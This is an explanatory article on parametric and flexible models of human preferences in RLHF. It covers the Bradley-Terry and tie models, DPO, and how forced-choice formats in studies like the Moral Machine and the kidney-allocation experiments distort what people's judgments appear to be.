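# Parametric and flexible models of human preferences in learning from feedback

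## How a preference model turns comparisons into a training signal

A preference model is a mathematical account of how people's values lead to the choices they make. Developers use such models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods in which people compare an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce outputs like the ones they chose. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula. Few people could specify in code what makes an answer about a cancer diagnosis both honest and kind, but most can read two answers and pick one.

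A choice between two answers carries little information by itself. The preference model interprets it by estimating how much better the chosen answer was, whether the same person would choose it again, and how it would compare with a third answer. The designer of a parametric model fixes the form of that interpretation in advance and learns only a limited set of numbers from data. In a flexible model, such as a neural network or an unrestricted curve, the form itself is largely learned from data. The difference matters ethically because a preference model can pass on only the distinctions its form can represent. If an annotator (a person who supplies comparisons for training) finds two answers impossible to compare, and the form cannot represent that judgment, collecting more comparisons will not change this.

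### From a click to a score

InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a typical example of learning from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors read prompts and ranked between four and nine answers to each. The researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Each pair records that, for prompt $x$, the annotator preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$.

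A utility function assigns each option a number for how much someone values it. A link function turns the difference between two options' utilities into the probability that the person chooses one over the other. A reward model is a utility function, usually a neural network, that is learned from data and used by developers to train an AI system. The policy is the system's rule for choosing outputs. In a language model, it is the probability of each possible answer given the prompt.

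To build the reward model, OpenAI took a language model that it had already fine-tuned on example answers, removed the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and trained the network to output a single number instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives this as the standard design, in sizes from 350 million parameters to 70 billion. The link function is almost always the logistic curve, and the combination of one score per option with a logistic link is the Bradley-Terry model:

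$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose two answers have scores 2 and 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The gap is the log odds that the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) interpret the output of their reward model this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

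Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison this means minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the annotator chose the answer with score 2, and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if they chose the answer with score 1. The training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

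The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people who independently pick a given answer with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every comparison were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would therefore correspond to a choice probability of about 0.84, rather than 0.73, and a score gap of about 1.6. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the gaps, but it suggests that the typical signal is modest.

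### Two derivations and a rival

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments that lead to this formula. Two of them matter most for human choice, and they start from different assumptions.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce began in 1959 with a condition on choice probabilities. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability that someone picks option $i$ from a full set $T$, and $p_S(i)$ the probability of picking it from a smaller set $S$. Luce's choice axiom requires

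$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

The axiom means that removing options does not change the relative odds among those that remain. If people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C is removed, they choose A with probability $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and B with probability 0.375, so the ratio of A to B is still 5 to 3. We can derive the Bradley-Terry model by giving each option a strength $\pi_i$ proportional to $p_T(i)$. Under the axiom, the chance of picking $i$ from any set is $\pi_i$ divided by the sum of the strengths in that set. For two options this is $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, and writing $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$ gives the formula above.

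Random utility theory begins instead with what goes on in the chooser. Each option has a fixed utility $r_i$, but at the moment of choice the person perceives $u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and takes whichever option seems better. The distribution of the noise determines the link function. Suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises as the limit when one takes the largest of many random draws. Then the probability that $u_i$ falls below a level $t$ is $\exp(-\pi_i e^{-t})$, again with $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$. Option $i$ wins when $u_j$ falls below the value that $u_i$ happens to take, so one adds up over all such values:

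$$P(i \succ j) = \int \exp(-\pi_j e^{-t})\, \pi_i e^{-t} \exp(-\pi_i e^{-t})\, dt = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} \int (\pi_i+\pi_j)\, e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-(\pi_i+\pi_j)e^{-t}\big)\, dt.$$

The last integral runs over a complete Gumbel density and therefore equals 1, which leaves $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$.

L. L. Thurstone had proposed the same set-up in 1927 with Gaussian noise (the ordinary bell curve), which replaces the logistic link with the cumulative Gaussian curve. Hamilton and colleagues credit Thompson and Singh with a later rationale for the two versions, which treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If people respond to the average stimulus, the noise is Gaussian, and if they respond to the largest, it is Gumbel (or one of two related distributions that lead to the same link). Both Hamilton and colleagues and *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*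 (2018) report very little practical difference, so most datasets can be fitted without settling which version is right. The curves differ noticeably only at the extremes. When they are scaled to agree closely in the middle, the weaker option at a logistic gap of 5 still wins about 0.7% of the time under Bradley-Terry but less than 0.2% under Thurstone.

The derivations also leave open where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one possibility, in which each person adds a fixed personal bias to the true utility of each answer and always chooses accordingly. The choice looks random only because the developer does not know which person will make it. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is again the Bradley-Terry formula. A probability of 0.73 might therefore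 describe one person who hesitates, or a hundred people of whom 73 firmly prefer the same answer. The formula is the same in both cases, although they are ethically very different.

The many ways of deriving the model are a weaker reason to use it than they may appear. Several of the derivations that Hamilton and colleagues collect start from sudden-death play-offs, pub pool or a wish for the simplest possible expression. A formula can follow naturally from all these starting points without describing how people weigh reasons.

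### What the form implies

The preference model's most consequential assumption is that one score can capture everything an annotator noticed about an answer, and that this score stays the same whichever answer it is compared with. In *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what goes into the score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the on-screen interface.

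A single score with a logistic link also yields strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter. For any three options, the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. If the first option is chosen with probability 0.73 in both of those comparisons, A must be chosen over C with probability 0.88. The model therefore cannot represent intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the classical version, which gives each option a separate score, reversing all three choices in such a loop does not change the fitted scores.

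Luce's axiom implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The rule has no visible effect when people see only pairs, but it matters when they choose from a longer list. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), for example, had annotators pick the best of four continuations of a text. If two answers, A and B, are equally good and a third is added that is B with one word changed, the model predicts a third of the votes for each, although one would expect A to keep about half and the near-copies to share the rest.

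The comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions give identical choice probabilities if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' example answers. A score of zero therefore doesn't separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Nor can comparisons within a prompt show that an answer with score 3 to one question is better than an answer with score 1 to another.

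Practitioners know most of these limitations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four as textbook limitations: the model doesn't allow ties, assumes preferences are transitive, ignores context and reduces all quality to one number. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, also state that real preferences violate the model's assumptions.

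### From scores to a changed policy

Once the reward model can score any answer, it stands in for the annotators. The language model produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

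$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, annotators judged only the style of a text, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

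The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets such training as Bayesian inference. On that interpretation the starting model is the prior belief about what to write, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence that updates it.

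If the starting model produces the earlier example's two answers, with scores 2 and 1, equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favours the better answer by $e^1$ to 1. When it gives one of the two, it gives the better one 73% of the time, the same share as in the annotators' choices. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the worse answer, even though annotators chose it 27% of the time.

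Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true utility has the same top answer. This holds when a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Under the penalised objective, however, the sizes of the gaps between rewards enter the exponent of the same formula, so a wrong link function can distort the policy even when every ranking is right.

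Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model in training, $\pi_\theta$:

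$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with each answer's score replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, but it still assumes that people choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

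### Which part is parametric

A preference model has at least six parts that can each be rigid or flexible independently of the others, so calling a model parametric or flexible is clear only if one says which part is meant. For example, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss combines a neural network, which people often call flexible, with the Bradley-Terry model, which they often call parametric.

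| Part of the model | Parametric version | More flexible version | Usual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Pick one of two | Ties, "cannot compare", graded scales, written comments | Rigid |
| How features combine | Weighted sum of named features | Neural network that learns features and their interactions | Flexible |
| The score | One number per option | Several numbers, or a number for each pair | Rigid |
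| Link function | Logistic or Gaussian curve | Curve learned from data | Rigid |
| Different people | One utility function for everybody | Functions that vary by person or group | Rigid |
| Error | Same noise in every comparison | Error that varies with the annotator or the question | Rigid |

A neural reward model can learn that a joke improves a wedding speech but spoils a letter of condolence. A weighted sum would miss this interaction unless its designer had written it in. A larger network may learn subtler interactions of this kind, but the other five rows still apply to it. It gives each answer a single number, the logistic curve turns gaps between those numbers into probabilities, and training averages the judgments of contractors who disagree on principle.

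The format of annotators' answers is also a design decision, made before any modelling. Lambert describes interfaces with a "tie" button, an eight-point scale with no neutral option, or single thumbs-up votes, but notes that almost everyone converts the results into chosen and rejected pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. The model may therefore receive less information than the annotators gave.

Raheja and Pochhi classify methods by their preference model, how they keep the policy near its starting point, and where their data comes from. In this classification, standard RLHF, DPO and several newer methods all use the Bradley-Terry model but differ in how they restrain the policy or gather data. The training algorithm can therefore change while the theory of human choice behind it stays the same.

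### How the form reached language models

Early preference models dealt with a limited set of items that were compared repeatedly. Thurstone worked in psychology, while Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. A separate score for each item works well in that setting, and it still does in public contests between chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite one with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

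In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. The developer also needs scores for answers that no annotator has seen. Statisticians had faced the same difficulty in scoring new sports teams. According to Sun and colleagues, Springall addressed it in 1973 by making the score a weighted sum of an item's features, work in the 1990s used spline curves, and today's models use neural networks. At each step the utility function became more flexible while the link stayed logistic. The need to predict scores for unseen items drove this change, but gave no comparable reason to change the rest of the model.

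*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had learned from comparisons in small problems with hand-written features. Christiano's team showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a neural reward function to their choices. In some respects this model was less rigid than its successors. People could declare two clips equally good, which counted as half a choice for each. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair from the data. The model also included a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Stiennon and colleagues then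 used it for summaries, with pairwise choices, and InstructGPT extended it to general instructions.

The idea that one number can represent what a person wants is much older than preference models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it from the Port-Royal Logic of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to modern utility theory. They argue that RLHF merged three previously distinct things: the costs of control engineering, which have clear optimal solutions; the rewards of reinforcement learning; and human preferences, which drift over time. They also point out that "value" means expected future reward in reinforcement learning and something closer to a moral principle in ordinary speech.

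### Reasons and predictors

A consideration is morally relevant if people would cite it as a reason for their judgement, for example that an answer was honest or that it put someone at risk. A feature can predict choices very well without being morally relevant. Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred the results even to summaries written by people. This may be partly because some annotators checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Those annotators would presumably have given accuracy as their reason, but a reward model that detected copying would still have predicted their choices.

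No list of features can separate, in advance, the reasons for a preference from features that merely predict it. Length is the standard example of a bias in reward models, and Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries accounted for about a third of their largest model's advantage over ordinary supervised training. But they also note that length is part of the task, since a summary has to trade brevity against coverage. Two readers can prefer the same longer summary for different reasons, one because it includes the crucial fact and the other because they take length as a sign of effort, and the comparison data will show the same choice for both.

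The definition has its own weakness, since people sometimes cite reasons that did not move them, but it still marks a difference of aim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an inference culture in economics, which mainly aims to understand the world, with a control culture in reinforcement learning, which mainly aims to act in it. For control, a feature that predicts choices is useful whether or not anyone would defend it as a reason. But if the trained system is meant to act on people's reasons, the preference model has to recover those reasons well enough that they still guide the policy when it produces answers unlike those the annotators saw.

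The meaning of a choice also depends on the annotators' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Where those aims conflict, the same person could choose differently between the same two answers, and only the choices made under the first instruction trained the reward model. The researchers describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

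## What a forced choice between two options leaves out

When a person must choose between two options and neither matches what they think, the dataset still records one of the options as their answer. No link function or neural network can later recover the judgment they were unable to give. The best-known study of moral preferences about machines shows how much this limitation can matter.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. In each scenario, the car either stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, 13 times per session. The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, passengers or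 pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The researchers inferred preferences from clicks using conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much each attribute of an option affects people's choices while the other attributes vary. For each factor, they calculated the probability that visitors spared characters with one attribute, such as youth, minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite attribute. The difference for age was 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so this difference corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four. Visitors also strongly favoured humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, and had weaker preferences for women over men and executives over homeless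 people.

The researchers called these averages "global moral preferences". They did not think policymakers had to follow these preferences, and pointed out that German guidelines from 2017 prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. But they warned of a strong backlash if a car that gave children no special status killed a child.

### Letting people refuse to rank lives

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the forced-choice format had produced some of these preferences. Someone who thinks a car should ignore sex cannot say so when the only options are to kill a man or a woman.

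For their first study, they recruited about 3,000 people in samples designed to resemble the US and UK populations, and kept the 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons who passed their attention checks. They asked about eight of the nine factors, one at a time. In the two-option condition, 1,129 people had to decide, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results, so the new sample and simpler questions had made little difference. The other 1,223 people had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When asked about women and men, 87.7% of the people with two options chose to save women, but 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

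The second study, with 843 Americans, tested whether people had liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. The reworded option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it when the people differed in sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

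In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on age, sex, status and similar features. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study was itself a forced choice between two packages, and neither suited a person who wanted cars to give priority to children but not to the rich.

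In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues (2020) accepted that their visitors had no explicit way to ask for equality. But they objected that the first study's wording favoured the third option, because only the other two contained the word "kill". The third option could have said, equally accurately, that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They noted that the second study's wording lay between these extremes, and that on half the questions it had lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points.

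They also argued that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when clicking, because every scenario involved at least one other factor. If millions had done so, age would have had no average effect. That is true, but the average would also be zero if half the visitors always saved the young and half always saved the old, so we can't tell from an average effect whether visitors shared a belief in equal treatment or were evenly split between opposing priorities.

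Their best evidence came from unpublished data. After judging the 13 accidents, visitors could adjust a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The most common final position was equality for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for age, number of lives, species or legal crossing. The only clear reversal was for social status, where visitors' clicks had favoured high-status characters but their most common slider position was equality. The researchers took this as a sign of an implicit bias that visitors would not want cars to act on. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's clicks, which probably pulled the answers towards those clicks. This makes the result for status more convincing, because people had to move away from the starting point, and the result for age less convincing.

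A later study helps show how much of the criticism holds. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" mixes impartiality, which only rules out certain facts as reasons, with a rule for what the car should then do. They asked 102 people about concrete impartial rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial rule 89.5% of the time when the victims were a man and a woman, 73.5% for a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41.2% for a child and an elderly person. Staying on course was the most popular rule (76.1%), followed by random choice (67.0%) and alternation (61.1%).

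The forced format made a preference for saving women look strong, but nearly everyone rejected that preference when given the option, under every wording tried so far. Status is similar, though the majorities are smaller. By contrast, support for equal treatment regardless of age fell from 77.3% in Bigman and Gray's first study to 61.1% in their second, and then to 41.2% with concrete rules, while the slider data favoured the young. The sample of 102 is small, but the Moral Machine may have been roughly right about age. Researchers could not have told from the forced choices alone which majorities would hold up once a third option was added.

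### When people would rather flip a coin

People also decline to choose when they lean clearly one way. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. In their first study, 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 cases. Another 62 could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 decisions, or about 30%.

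Datasets usually either count such answers as both a win and a loss or drop them. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, counts ties the first way, and its developers also suggested dropping them. If either method preserved what people think, it would reproduce the votes of the group that had to choose.

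| Share of votes for the more popular patient | Forced to choose | Coin flips dropped | Each flip counted as half a vote for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 63% | 86% | 71% |
| Question 10 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| All 15 questions | 83% | 89% | 77% |

Over all 15 questions combined, dropping the flips exaggerates the majority and splitting them shrinks it. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods at the 1% level, but their test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Results for single questions are noisy with groups this small, but splitting comes closer on question 1 and dropping comes closer on question 10, so there is no sign that one correction would work everywhere.

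Question 10 shows what can happen when a developer's software accepts only chosen and rejected options. When people could flip a coin, 22 picked one patient, 5 picked the other and 35 flipped. Splitting the flips evenly gives 39.5 votes to 22.5, which is a score gap of $\ln(39.5/22.5) \approx 0.56$ under the Bradley-Terry model. The people who had to choose voted 54 to 6, a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If the two groups were alike, about 34 of the 35 people who flipped would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose.

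Suppose a developer trains a policy on the smaller gap, using the penalised objective described earlier with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that favours neither patient. The odds become $e^{0.56/0.1}$ to 1, or roughly 280 to 1. The trained system gives the kidney to the same patient almost every time, although more than half the people who were offered a lottery wanted one.

McElfresh and colleagues describe a typical case, in which two patients are identical except that one drinks slightly more. People who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. The researchers suggest that a survey without that option is biased against anyone who drinks more than average.

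### Four reasons for not choosing

A missing answer can mean at least four things, and each calls for different behaviour from a system that learns from it.

The person may be indifferent because the two options are equally good. A slight improvement to either would then make them prefer it, and without one the system can choose whichever is convenient. Or the person may be uncertain, because they suspect that one patient has the stronger claim but lack the facts or the time to think it through. In that case, the system should look for more information or leave the decision open.

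People can know exactly which option they prefer and still refuse on principle to choose. Someone may prefer the lighter drinker but believe that one drink a day should not decide who lives, or that the decision isn't theirs to make. McElfresh and colleagues cite psychological research in which people avoided moral decisions because they did not want to "play god". More facts about the patients would not resolve these objections. Such a person wants a fair procedure, or wants somebody else to decide.

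Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good, so a slight improvement to one need not settle the choice. An annotator might find two answers incomparable when one is kinder and the other more candid.

The button people press rarely shows whether they are indifferent, unsure or refusing on principle. "Flip a coin" fits indifference and principled refusal equally well. The pattern on question 10 suggests refusal more than indifference, because indifferent people should split about evenly when forced to choose. It doesn't prove refusal, since people who are unsure but lean slightly one way would behave similarly. It could help to improve one option a little and ask again, or to ask people for their reason.

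### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties decades ago. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two standard versions, which are based on different ideas.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges cannot detect small differences. A judge perceives the gap between two options with some noise, as in random utility theory, but declares a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. With $d = r_i - r_j$ as the true gap,

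$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives back the Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson (1970) wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, so that the odds between two options stay the same whether or not people can declare a tie. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which leads to

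$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu\, e^{(r_i+r_j)/2}}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{(r_i+r_j)/2}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu\, e^{(r_i+r_j)/2}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are in Davidson's model. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha = \ln 3$ for the Rao-Kupper model and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson's, so that equally good options tie half the time in both. For two answers with scores 2 and 1, the Rao-Kupper model then predicts that the better answer wins 47.5% of the time, the worse one wins 10.9%, and they tie 41.5%. Davidson's model predicts 38.7%, 14.3% and 47.0%. With ties dropped, the odds in favor of the better answer are about 4.4 to 1 under Rao-Kupper and 2.7 to 1 under Davidson, which is exactly what the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives.

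If Davidson's model were right, dropping the coin flips from the kidney data would reproduce the forced votes, but over the 15 questions it does not. Fitted to the answers on question 10, the Rao-Kupper model implies that about 71% of people would pick the more popular patient if they had to choose, but 90% did.

Both models also treat closeness as the only reason for a tie. McElfresh and colleagues use a more general form, in which declining to choose has a score of its own:

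$$P(\text{response } k) = \frac{e^{S_k}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores for picking each patient, and $S_0$ is the score for flipping a coin. If $S_0$ is constant and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the utility gap in each direction, people flip when the patients are close in utility. With other scores, people flip when both patients are highly deserving, when neither is, when the utility gap is large, or when neither patient is better in every respect.

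The researchers fitted these versions to 106 people who had each judged 40 pairs and flipped a coin at least once. The best explanation for flipping was that the patients were closely matched for 29 people, that both were highly deserving for 22, that one was far better for 11, and that both were undeserving for 8. The version in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect was best for nobody. A small neural network did best for 30 people, but it does not show why they flipped. Each fit used only 20 answers, and several versions predicted new answers almost equally well, so the best version for any one person is uncertain. Still, the counts suggest that some people flip for reasons other than a close match. The researchers found it odd that anyone would flip because one patient was far better. Such a person may be objecting to ranking patients by these features at all,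 but the model cannot represent that objection.

### Training on ties

Developers of language models often remove near-ties before training. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, who kept only pairs in which annotators rated one response as better or significantly better. One practical reason is that when Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling one answer in each as the winner, the trained models translated and summarised less well.

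They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, so that a clear preference pushes the two scores apart and a tie pulls them together. Trained with tied pairs included, these versions produced about the same quality as standard DPO trained without them, and the policy stayed closer to its starting model.

The effect on the scores was larger. On pairs of translations of nearly equal quality, a model trained only on clear preferences gave an average score gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. The average was near zero only because strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled out. Rao-Kupper training reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It also raised the share of ties the model recognised correctly from 33.1% to 71.7%, but lowered the share of clear preferences it recognised from 87.1% to 74.5%.

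Tie-aware losses have since spread to other tasks. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses one to train a reward model for generated video, so that tied clips receive similar scores. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the Rao-Kupper model to score moral arguments in a tournament where many contests end in a tie.

Chen and colleagues took their ties from pairs that an automatic measure scored nearly equally, not from people who declined to choose, so their results concern indifference. If an annotator refuses on principle and the developer records a tie, the same loss will train the model to treat the two answers as equally good. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by giving annotators a separate "cannot compare" option, though they did not train on those comparisons.

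### Language models that rarely decline

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave the kidney cases, including the option to flip a coin, to language models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models almost never chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less often than people did. The models also rarely took the third option when the researchers replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

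The models' answers were more uniform than people's even when the models had to choose. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. A user who consulted one of the models would see little sign that people disagree about these cases.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy in predicting new decisions when the coin was available. None of the four had flipped a coin before this training, and they often did afterwards. But more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people in this dataset flipped about 30% of the time, as in the earlier study, a model that flipped at random would make about 70% of its flips in cases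 where the person had chosen, so the models had learned to decline to choose but had learned little about when to do so.

Some of these errors were unavoidable because the training data described the two patients but not the person deciding. In McElfresh and colleagues' second study, 26 of the 132 people never flipped a coin, and a model could not identify them from the patients' descriptions.

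## How people combine moral considerations, and which models recover it

People who do choose between two patients, or two groups of pedestrians, usually have several considerations to weigh at once. The simplest account of how they do this is an additive utility function, which multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the results. For a kidney patient, it might be

$$u(x) = w_1 \cdot \text{dependents} + w_2 \cdot \text{decades of life gained} - w_3 \cdot \text{drinks per day}.$$

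With a logistic link, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two patients' features, or equivalently a Bradley-Terry model whose utility function is also parametric. Its weights are easy to interpret. If they are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, one dependent counts for as much as two extra decades of life or four fewer drinks a day. The model applies the same trade-offs to every patient in every comparison, but many people don't make moral judgments that way.

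### What a weighted sum cannot express

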